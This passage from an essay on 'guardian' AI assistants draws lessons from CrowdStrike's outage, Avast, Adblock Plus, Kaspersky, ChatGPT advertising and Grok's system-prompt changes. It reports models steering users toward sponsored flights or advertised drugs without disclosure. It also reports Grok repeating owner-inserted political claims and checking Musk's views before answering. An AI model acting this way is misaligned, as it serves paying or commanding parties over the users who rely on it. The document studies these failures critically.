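A guardian assistant has a similar division between its model weights and its instructions. Its supplier might test new weights for weeks, then rewrite the instructions in an afternoon because a new scam is spreading. One added sentence can change the verdict on thousands of emails, and a user who refuses new weights would still receive that sentence.

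If a supplier staged the instructions as well, the last users to get a new rule would have no protection from the scam while they waited. A supplier could compromise by sending urgent rules to everyone at once if they only add a warning, and staging any rule that hides or rewrites content. A mistaken warning does harm too, but the user can still read the original email.

### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Machines that connected after that were safe, but those that had already crashed generally couldn't download the correction because they crashed again when they restarted.

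Technicians therefore had to start machines in a restricted mode and delete the file. Many machines had encrypted disks, each of which needed its own recovery key. Microsoft published instructions and scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July.

A broken guardian could similarly block its own repair. If a filtering guardian starts blocking legitimate email, it may also block the supplier's message about the fault. The supplier needs a way to reach users that doesn't pass through the guardian, and users need an off switch that works even when the guardian doesn't.

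### What changed by 2026

CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages too, starting with a small test group and moving to successively larger groups if no problems appear. If the July file had gone to only 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Customers can also choose where and when to install new rules, though those who wait go without the newest protection in the meantime.

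Microsoft now requires members of its partner programme for security companies to release updates gradually and monitor the effects, as *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains. Microsoft also announced quick machine recovery, a tool that can send a fix to a computer that can't start normally. It works through a separate recovery system, so technicians may not have to visit each machine after another such failure.

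Companies still want to update their protection quickly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) describes how Microsoft began separating updates to its threat-detection software for businesses from the monthly Windows updates. Improvements no longer have to wait for the next monthly release, but if Microsoft releases them sooner, there will be less time to find mistakes.

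Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. Microsoft discussed the idea with security companies in September 2024 and published their comments in *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). ESET, an antivirus company, said kernel access had to remain an option so that products could detect and block future threats. The participants also discussed whether software outside the kernel would be fast enough and how to stop attackers from tampering with it. David Weston, who leads Windows security at Microsoft, later told the trade magazine CRN that dozens of companies had sent specifications for what they would need, some of them hundreds of pages long.

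Others worried about competition. Microsoft had told the Financial Times that it hadn't ruled out blocking kernel access completely, and the technology site The Stack pointed out that this could put rivals of Microsoft's Defender at a disadvantage. A company that controls the operating system could justify a rule that weakens its competitors by calling it a safety measure. But the objecting companies also had an interest in keeping their access, so both sides had a commercial stake in what they said security requires.

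So far Microsoft has given security products an alternative to kernel drivers but hasn't banned the drivers. Microsoft's *What's next* announced in November 2026 that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. Windows now notifies a security product of activity such as file changes or new programs starting, and the product can block it without its own kernel driver. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027, but describes it as a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel. So more than two years after the outage, Falcon still ran in the kernel, and CrowdStrike hadn't promised to move it out.

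*Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, an article on the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, adds that a security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules. Detection will also depend more on one central component of Windows. A mistake in that component could affect the products of every company that uses it, whereas the 2024 mistake in CrowdStrike's driver did not affect computers protected by its competitors.

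### One guardian supplier or ten

If one company supplied everyone's guardian and had a 1% chance each year of releasing a seriously bad update, all the guardians would fail at the same time once a century on average.

Now suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of users, with the same 1% risk, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

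so some tenth of users has a bad year about once a decade. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. But the average share of users affected per year is still 1%, because failures are about ten times as frequent and a tenth as large.

This assumes the suppliers have nothing important in common. Training a large language model is expensive, so most suppliers would probably build on one of a few existing models. Suppose all ten use the same one, and half of each supplier's 1% risk comes from that model and half from its own software. A bad update to the model then breaks all ten guardians at once.

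| Arrangement | Average share of users affected per year | Yearly chance that some users are affected | Yearly chance that all users are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent suppliers | 1% | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Ten suppliers with a shared model | 1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

With the shared model, everyone's guardian fails together once in 200 years. Having ten suppliers only halves the risk of a general failure, although a user would see ten brands. The custom feeds on Bluesky had a similar weakness, since one tool hosted most of them.

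Whether ten independent suppliers are better than one depends on how harm grows with the number of people affected. If a million failures do a million times as much harm as one, ten suppliers bring no benefit on average. They could make things worse, because small companies may test their updates less carefully. If each had a 3% risk of failure, compared with 1% for a single large supplier, the average harm would triple.

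But a general failure probably does more harm per person. After a crash, organizations that still have working computers can take over some of the work. Similarly, someone whose guardian misleads her may have a friend with a different guardian who can warn her about a bad offer. If every guardian makes the same mistake, her friends are likely to confirm it. The harm also depends on who is affected. CrowdStrike's update reached less than 1% of Windows machines but grounded flights, and a guardian popular among journalists could mislead many people who have never used it.

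Suppliers that share a model could regain some independence by adopting new versions at different times. The first to switch would serve as a test group for the others. This works only if the model's owner keeps the old version available and the first supplier notices when something is wrong.

### Passing everything or blocking everything

When a guardian stops working, the software around it can either let every message through (failing open) or block every message (failing closed). CrowdStrike's driver accidentally failed closed, because the computers it crashed could not run any program, malicious or legitimate.

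An advisory guardian naturally fails open, because the user already sees the original messages. The designers of a filtering guardian have to choose whether it fails open or closed, and an attacker can exploit either choice. If it fails open, he can crash it and then send a manipulative email. If it fails closed, he can crash it to cut the user off from her mail, including any warning from her bank.

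Failing open seems better for most reading. Most messages are honest, and a customer who reads a misleading email from her insurer can still think it over. Failing closed makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient or sending someone a password. Ordinary code could therefore show her all her mail while the guardian is down, but delay those actions until the guardian works again or she confirms them another way.

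She also has to know that the guardian is down, or she may take its silence as approval. After years of relying on it, she may be less careful than someone who never had one. The software could show her a fixed warning, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, until the guardian recovers. Displaying the warning doesn't require a language model, so the software could still do it while the guardian's model is down.

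### Bad updates that cause no crash

These precautions depend on someone noticing the failure. In July 2024 that was easy because screens went blue around the world, and Windows sent Microsoft crash reports from customers who had agreed to share them. CrowdStrike monitors its staged releases for similarly obvious signs, which are crashes, slow computers and sudden jumps in false alarms.

A bad guardian update might produce none of these. Suppose a guardian flags 5% of an insurer's emails as manipulative, and an update lowers this to 4%. A customer who gets two emails a month from the insurer wouldn't notice. The supplier would need about 6,700 of the insurer's emails under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. A large supplier might collect that many quickly, but it would have to test each sender separately. If it tested 10,000 senders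 at the usual 5% significance level, it would get about 500 apparent changes by chance. Even if it found a real change, it wouldn't know which version was right, because the old one may have been too suspicious.

The supplier could learn more by running both versions on the same set of messages before release and having people read the ones that get different verdicts. This also takes far fewer messages, because the messages don't vary between versions. But the set has to include the kind of message that the update affects. CrowdStrike ran its tests repeatedly and missed the fault because every test allowed any value in the 21st field. A set with no insurance emails would likewise miss the guardian's new leniency toward insurers.

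A crash also limits its own damage somewhat, because nobody can keep relying on a computer that won't start, but users would keep following the advice of a guardian whose judgment had become slightly worse. The computers worked as before once technicians had deleted CrowdStrike's file. Withdrawing a bad guardian update would restore the guardian, but a customer who had renewed her policy on its advice would still be paying 12% more.

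## Protective software that served other interests

CrowdStrike's update harmed its customers by mistake. Protective software can also work as its maker intends and still work against its users, if somebody else pays the maker or can give the maker orders. Companies paid Avast for its users' browsing histories, and advertisers pay the owner of Adblock Plus when it lets their advertisements through. The United States banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because it feared what the Russian government could order the company to do.

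### Avast's sale of browsing histories

Avast told people that its browser extensions would "block annoying tracking cookies" and that its desktop software would shield their privacy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, those products had been collecting users' web searches and the addresses of the pages they visited since at least 2014.

Avast sold the records through its subsidiary Jumpshot, a former antivirus rival that it had bought and turned into an analytics company. Jumpshot had more than 100 buyers between 2014 and 2020. One of them, the advertising group Omnicom, signed a contract in 2017 for an "All Clicks Feed" covering half of the customers in six countries and paid about $2 million a year, The Record reported, citing the FTC's complaint.

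Avast said in its defence that a special algorithm removed identifying information before the data left the company. But the FTC found that the records could still include a unique number for each browser, every website it had visited, the exact times, and the user's city. Suppose a shop buys this data, and its own files show that a named customer ordered curtains at 14:03:27. The shop looks for a browser that reached its order page at that second. If it finds only one, it can use that browser's number to find everything else she looked at, such as a page about cancer symptoms. Removing her name from the data doesn't protect her, because the shop already knows her name. Omnicom's contract expressly allowed it to combine the data with data brokers' records on individual people.

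Avast settled the case in 2024, so no court tested the allegations. The company had to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising, and delete the data it had given Jumpshot, along with any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it. The payment averages $2.75 million a year over six years of sales, not much more than Omnicom alone agreed to pay. A penalty of that size wouldn't deter a company that thought it had a good chance of never getting caught.

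Users had little chance of noticing the sales, because the software could go on stopping viruses as before. A guardian assistant would hold more revealing records than Avast did, including which warnings the user had ignored and which arguments had changed her mind. A manipulator would probably pay more for those records than for a list of websites.

### Adblock Plus and its paid exceptions

Adblock Plus, a browser extension made by the German company eyeo, blocks advertisements but by default lets through "Acceptable Ads" that meet criteria set by a committee. For example, these ads must be clearly labeled and can't be pop-ups or videos that play automatically. Users can turn the exceptions off in the settings. Acceptable Ads reached 250 million people a month, according to eyeo (2022).

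Adblock Plus charges only large companies, those that gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month from the exceptions, and has said that 90% of participants pay nothing. If 5% of a website's visitors block ads, the site needs 200 million views a month to reach the threshold. The Next Web (2015) gives the fee as 30% of the revenue gained. If the extra views earned $2 per thousand, a company with 10 million of them would gain $20,000 a month and pay $6,000 of it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all made deals, according to Sophos (2015).

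Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, argues that advertising keeps most websites free. It wants people to be able to block annoying advertisements without punishing every site that needs the money. This position is reasonable, and its criteria for acceptable advertisements give advertisers a reason to behave better. However, eyeo earns fees only on advertisements that get through, so it gains when the criteria are loose and when users leave the default setting alone.

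Adblock Plus treats its users much better than Avast did, because it publishes the rule, the advertisements are visible on the page, and anyone can turn them off. A guardian's provider could copy the scheme and charge the insurer 30% of the extra renewals it gets from emails that the guardian lets pass without comment. Publishing the rule would then help less, because a user can't see a warning that her guardian has left out. Criteria about the form of emails would also miss the main problem, since the insurer could label its email properly, avoid pop-ups, and still invent the midnight deadline.

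### The case against Kaspersky

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to new American customers and from updating existing customers' software. The sales ban took effect on 20 July and the update ban on 29 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the department's reasons.

Some facts about Kaspersky were not in dispute. The company develops much of its software in Russia, and it didn't deny that Russian law obliges it to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its software ran in the kernel of its customers' computers, where it could read their files, and it received regular updates.

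The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Russia could use Kaspersky to collect Americans' data, install malicious software, or withhold descriptions of new viruses from chosen customers. The published decision bases its case on these possibilities and doesn't describe any occasion when Kaspersky did such things, although the detailed appendix is confidential. The bureau also put three Kaspersky companies on a trade blacklist, accusing them of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. Its press release announcing this, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), contains no evidence for the charge.

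Kaspersky (2024) denied threatening American security and accused the department of acting on "theoretical concerns" and the political climate. It had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The bureau replied that the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at will and that its engineers could build hidden flaws into the software. It also said the proposed safeguards would not stop Kaspersky from withholding updates or telling Russian hackers which computers ran software with known flaws.

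These objections hold even if Kaspersky was innocent. An inspector can establish that today's program contains nothing harmful, but not that every customer will get next month's update. A government that had an update withheld would be acting like the broker who pays a hostile warden to stay silent. But every security company operates under some government's laws, so a customer abroad could raise similar worries about American software. The department's case therefore depended on its judgment of Russia as much as on anything about antivirus software, and a guardian's user would have to judge her provider's government in the same way.

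### The switch to UltraAV

Kaspersky then used its power over its customers' computers, though not in the way the department had feared. In early September 2024 it agreed to transfer its American customers, about one million by SecurityWeek's estimate, to UltraAV, an antivirus program from the American company Pango. From 17 September an update removed Kaspersky's software from Windows computers and installed UltraAV. Mac and phone users had to install it themselves, according to Slashdot's *Kaspersky Defends Stealth Swap of Antivirus Software on US Computers*.

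Some Kaspersky customers woke up to find UltraAV, a security program they didn't recognize, running on their computers. Kaspersky and the company behind UltraAV replied that Kaspersky had emailed customers about two weeks earlier, and that anyone who cancelled in time would not have received UltraAV. But according to Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Rolls Back for US Customers, Makes Way for UltraAV*, the emails didn't mention that the switch would be automatic. Some people couldn't find the email, and others complained that UltraAV came back after they had removed it.

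The companies defended the switch as a safety measure. Kaspersky was about to lose the right to update its software, and Pango told SecurityWeek that many users would certainly have ended up unprotected if they had had to act themselves (*Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*). This is probably true, but an update that can install a new program can also display a question first, and install the program only for people who say yes or don't answer before the deadline.

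Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, said Kaspersky "had total control of your machine". In practice, a company that has the right to update a program can also replace it. People who had chosen Kaspersky got an engine that apparently came from an Indian company, Max Secure Software. A guardian's replacement could be harder to notice, because the new model could keep the old one's name, voice and window. The user's trust in the old model would also carry over to the new one.

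### Access, inspection and a second party

All three products needed deep access to work, and ordinary users couldn't inspect how they used it. Besides its users, each company had to consider a party that paid it or could command it. That party can be the company's own owner, as the changes to Grok's instructions show.

A guardian also needs deep access, and inspection can miss some of what it does. A technically skilled user might have caught Avast's software sending data out, but when a guardian decides to say nothing, there is no outgoing traffic to detect. Most of the remedies therefore try to remove the second party or limit what it can get from the provider.

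### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT acquired a second party of this kind, advertisers, on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads to some American adults who use the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI has since announced expansions to eight more countries, including Canada, Britain, Brazil and Japan. It doesn't sell ChatGPT as a guardian, but a customer can use it as one, for example by pasting in her insurer's email and asking whether to renew.

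Under the rules in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements don't influence answers and appear separately under a clear label. The company says it keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells users' data to them. Users can turn off personalization, and some paid plans have no advertisements. OpenAI also promises to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

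OpenAI chooses an advertisement by comparing those available with the current conversation, the user's past chats and her earlier responses to advertisements. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the selection as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by its relevance to get a score, and the bidder with the highest score wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If the insurer bids $4 with a relevance of 0.9, it scores 3.6, while a competitor that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6 scores 3.0. The insurer wins and pays 3.0 / 0.9, or about $3.33.

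OpenAI's rules let the insurer pay for an advertisement below the answer but not for changes to the answer. The insurer never sees the chat, but it can still benefit from what the customer writes there. If she mentions that she is afraid of being uninsured tonight, an insurance advertisement becomes more relevant when she is easiest to rush.

OpenAI has already loosened some of its advertising rules. At launch it excluded ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, though it still excludes them near politics and conversations about a user's own physical or mental health. In July SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 29% of the commercial healthcare questions it tried.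 These were shopping questions, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule about personal health.

PPC Land reported that OpenAI also changed its privacy policy to let advertisers send it data about people's purchases. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* describes the new policy as a departure from the January promise, although the policy doesn't authorize the sale of data. The Commerce Department's objection to Kaspersky's internal policies also applies here, because a company can change its own rules.

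It can also be unclear what counts as an advertisement. In December 2025, before the test began, a paying user asking about disk encryption saw a suggestion to shop at the American retail chain Target. *OpenAI denies showing Ads on ChatGPT after user complaints* (Nigam) reports that OpenAI called it a suggestion for a partner company's app. OpenAI's chief research officer admitted that the company "fell short", and the company turned the suggestions off. A user who wonders why an assistant mentioned a shop may not care whether the shop paid for that particular mention.

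### Experiments on sponsored answers

Outside researchers have mostly used laboratory experiments to test how language models respond to advertising. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without its actual advertisements.

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as assistants that could recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The operator's instructions mentioned that sponsored bookings would benefit the company, but didn't tell the model to recommend them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that most of the models recommended the expensive flight anyway. According to Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), the researchers point out that ChatGPT's current advertisements sit outside the text of the answer. Their result is therefore a warning about what a provider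 could do with one mild sentence in its instructions.

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested four requests that a user can add to her question. The best of them cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two models from OpenAI. Asking for a table of the options works well, perhaps because the prices then appear side by side. Someone choosing a flight can easily add such a request, but it helps less with a guardian that screens email unasked, because the user doesn't know there was a choice to make.

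Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York tested how drug advertisements affect AI models' answers to medical cases. They gave 12 models 33 cases, with or without a labelled advertisement for a real drug just before the case, and collected 258,559 answers. The models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. In written answers, they repeated about half of the advertisement's claims but mentioned the advertisement only 30% of the time, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026).

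The models generally resisted advertisements for inferior or unproven products, so the effect appeared mainly when several treatments were reasonable. A doctor checking any one answer would find nothing wrong with it. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that an earlier version of the study found the largest shifts in Google's models and little change in Anthropic's.

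The experiment put the advertisement into the text that the model read, whereas an advertisement in a separate box below a finished answer can't influence that answer. But OpenAI has said that users may soon be able to ask questions about an advertisement they see. The model would presumably have to read the advertisement to answer, and the advertisement might then affect the rest of the conversation.

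An outsider could test whether showing advertisements changes ChatGPT's recommendations by asking the same questions from two matched groups of free accounts, one with advertisements on and one with them off. OpenAI's February announcement says free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages. If the answers recommended an advertiser 20% of the time without advertisements and 22% with them, the tester would need about 6,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if OpenAI had trained the underlying model to favour advertisers, both groups would get the same biased answers and the test would not detect the bias.

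The commercial pressure is real even if OpenAI keeps its promises. Microsoft's Copilot assistant also carries advertisements, and *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a 20-day trial of a new system for choosing them. The system raised a standard measure of advertising revenue by 22% and showed advertisements 74% more often. Its designers tried to show them only when they were unlikely to harm the user's experience. Engineers who can measure revenue within weeks, but can't easily measure whether users made worse decisions, will tend to improve revenue.

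### Payment by the user alone

The simplest way to remove a paying second party is to have the user pay the full cost. OpenAI's Plus plan has no ads, and Anthropic has said it will keep its assistant Claude ad-free, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*.

Go subscribers pay $8 a month and still see advertisements, so paying something isn't enough to avoid them. A provider that sells both kinds of plan also has mixed motives. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of such a provider, identifies the central problem as funding the service with advertising without removing people's reasons to pay for a better plan. A provider could solve it by making the free guardian worse. The paper also points out that a more capable model makes advertising more valuable too, because it understands a user's needs better. Improving the model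 therefore doesn't weaken the temptation.

People with little money, including some of those who most need protection, would also be left with guardians funded by advertisers. Paying for a guardian does not stop others from commanding or replacing it, either. Kaspersky replaced its antivirus with UltraAV on paying customers' computers.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and many others who act for somebody else owe that person a duty of loyalty. They must act in her interests, avoid conflicts of interest unless she consents, and not use her confidential information for their own profit. In the 2010s the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold personal data, and called these companies "information fiduciaries". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the law of agency to analyse AI agents, and treats loyalty as one of the main problems they raise.

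A duty of this kind would have made the case against Avast simpler. The FTC relied heavily on the gap between what Avast promised and what it did, so a company that promised nothing might have been harder to pursue. Under a duty of loyalty, selling users' histories without their agreement would be wrong whatever Avast had advertised. Recommending a flight that costs twice as much in order to earn a commission would also be a clear breach. Adblock Plus would probably be safe if its users understood the fees, although a court might doubt that leaving a default setting alone amounts to consent.

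In 2019, David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC when it acted against Avast, objected to Balkin's idea. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business that depends on advertising can't easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. The objection is strongest against advertising companies and weaker against a guardian paid for by its user, because the user's interests are then closer to the company's.

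It is also unclear what loyalty requires of a guardian. A lawyer can usually ask her client what he wants, but asking wouldn't settle the question for the gambler, who wants both to bet and to stop. A provider could defend almost any intervention as loyal to what the user would want on reflection. Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding specific acts, such as taking money from anyone whose messages the guardian judges. But a private duty wouldn't protect users from a government, because a company can't lawfully refuse a valid order just because its customers would object.

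### Outside audits

A court can punish disloyalty only after someone detects it. The Avast order, which the FTC made final later in 2024, requires an outside assessment within 180 days and another every two years for 20 years, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). An assessor who examined the data leaving the company would probably have found Jumpshot's sales, which went on for about six years. Assessments every two years are too infrequent for a guardian AI, because the provider could change its instructions and restore them before the next assessment.

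Throughout the year, an auditor could instead run the name-swapping test suggested for the warden, using ordinary accounts and without identifying herself. She would include companies that advertise with the provider. Secrecy matters because a provider that recognizes the tests can behave well only while they run, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when they detected an emissions test. Attestation could also prove that the program she inspected is the one running on users' servers.

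Such tests work best on biases that affect many people. If a government ordered a provider to mislead twelve journalists, an auditor using invented accounts would probably never see the misleading answers. The Commerce Department similarly worried that Kaspersky could withhold updates from selected customers while everyone else, including the inspectors, received them.

### Leaving with one's data

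A user who distrusts her guardian should be able to switch to another. But if the old one has spent five years learning about her, a new one will start out much worse, and the provider can count on her staying. European data protection law gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. Regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what the company has inferred from that data, and those inferences are a large part of what makes a guardian useful.

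The easiest things to move are written ones, such as her corrections, her rules about what to flag, and the log Branwen proposes. A model's weights are much harder, because a change learned by one model generally can't be copied into a different one. Schneier's separate data store would make switching easier, because it would keep her data outside the old guardian.

Easy switching puts pressure on providers even if few people switch, but only over faults that users know about. Avast's customers had no reason to leave while its sales of their data were secret. Leaving also doesn't retrieve data that a company has already sold, which is why the FTC had to order Avast to delete Jumpshot's data.

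Portability creates risks of its own. A scammer would like a person to export a complete file of what she fears, owns and believes, so the software should delay the transfer and confirm it with her through another channel. Any false memories that an attacker had planted would also move to the new guardian.

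## Grok, a public fact-checker whose owner changed its instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X, where Grok answers users in public. Anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer about a minute later. This makes Grok the nearest thing so far to a guardian for a mass audience, although it checks only the posts that people ask about. The worry with Grok is its owner, who has strong political views and posts them on X, whereas the worry with Avast and Kaspersky was outsiders who could pay or command the company.

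### Over a million requests

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language posts on X asking Grok or a rival bot from Perplexity for a fact-check between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of the paper lowers the count to 1,555,275, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). The news site Indicator reports that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 77% of the users in its sample had called on Grok just once, and that few people besides the person asking saw its replies.

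Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. In the later version of the study, which uses 188 posts, the agreement rates were 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok comes close to a human expert by this measure, but the measure is loose because the experts often disagree. On posts that both bots rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called the claim true and the other called it false.

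Grok does worse on breaking news, when people have the most reason to ask. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting answers from Grok in the first days of that war. The British charity Full Fact started testing chatbots on new false claims in February 2026 and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, Grok mistook a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

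People also react to Grok according to their politics. Users who ask it for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true for Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently, which did not happen with Perplexity. An owner's reputation can therefore make a guardian less persuasive to half its potential users, even when its answer is right.

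X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections. It is much slower than Grok and covers much less. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and found that only 3.3% displayed a note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. X's rules don't allow notes that confirm a post to appear under it, so of the two systems, only Grok can tell users that a post is true. Users have little to check Grok's answers against, since only 30% of them named a source or gave a link.

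Indicator cites research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou suggesting that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok arrived. If Grok gradually replaces the notes, one company's instructions will replace the judgment of many independent people.

### What changed in 2025

Those instructions are in the system prompt, text that the company places before every conversation and that users don't normally see. In February 2025 someone at xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore all sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line, according to VentureBeat. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed it. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved (Fortune (2025)). In a separate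 post, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI prided itself on leaving its prompts open to users, but Grok's prompt included an instruction not to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident (The Decoder (2025)).

The second change came in the early hours of 14 May. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about something else, such as the streaming service Max. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that when users asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the idea. The company stopped the replies the same day. Late on 15 May it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political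 topic, and said that somebody, whom it didn't name, had got around its review of prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

When an AI expert asked Grok who might have changed the prompt, it called Musk the "most likely" person, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. This was a guess, because although a model can sometimes repeat its instructions, it has no record of who wrote them.

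xAI promised to publish its prompts on the website GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. These were sensible steps. If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee had twice been able to change what Grok told everyone. In that case the trusted computing base had included every person at xAI who could edit the prompt or get around the review.

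In June Musk publicly attacked Grok for citing Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that he has sued. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* quotes him as writing, "Your sourcing is terrible." By 8 July xAI had instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users were complaining of a tilt to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*), though nobody called the new instruction unauthorized.

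The same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and X users spread screenshots. xAI switched off the bot's text replies, deleted posts and later apologized. xAI said an update, active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, which made it copy extremists. The programmer Simon Willison found that the first instruction was not in the prompts xAI had published since May.

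A fourth problem appeared within days, when xAI released Grok 4. Asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. Users noticed because the software listed its searches. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, because it knew it was Grok 4 from xAI, looked up the views of xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company" (statement quoted in Willison (2025)). On this account, the habit came from the trained model's behavior rather than from a line in the prompt telling it to consult Musk. xAI adjusted the prompt to discourage the searches.

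### The record since then

In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk said people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts. An outsider couldn't tell from the replies alone whether the users, the instructions or the training had caused the compliments.

xAI had also launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, that autumn. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that its articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones. Its entries on two left-of-centre politicians also gave more space to alleged controversies, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, while Grokipedia had no feature that let readers see what had changed, according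 to PolitiFact (2025).

In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published a test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with almost 36% across all four chatbots. Grok's slanted answers mostly leaned right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left (The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*). Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its judgments of slant also need checking.

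Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok has often contradicted Musk, for instance on immigration, so it would be wrong to call it simply his mouthpiece. Renault and colleagues also found that in 2025 both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Users cannot tell from Grok's answers whether a rightward lean in 2026 comes from instructions, from training on posts from X, or from a sincere attempt to correct a leftward lean.

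### Why people noticed

The 2025 changes were easy to catch because they were crude. Someone who asks about a streaming service and gets a reply about South Africa can tell something is wrong, even if she knows nothing about South Africa. The February instruction was also crude, since it named the two men it protected.

The replies were also public. Strangers could compare screenshots, and CNBC reporters could ask Grok questions and get the same kind of answer. Anyone can still study the bot this way, and in 2026 Indicator built a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests, with Grok's typical verdict on each. Because every user had the same prompt, a person who extracted it could see the instructions behind everyone's replies.

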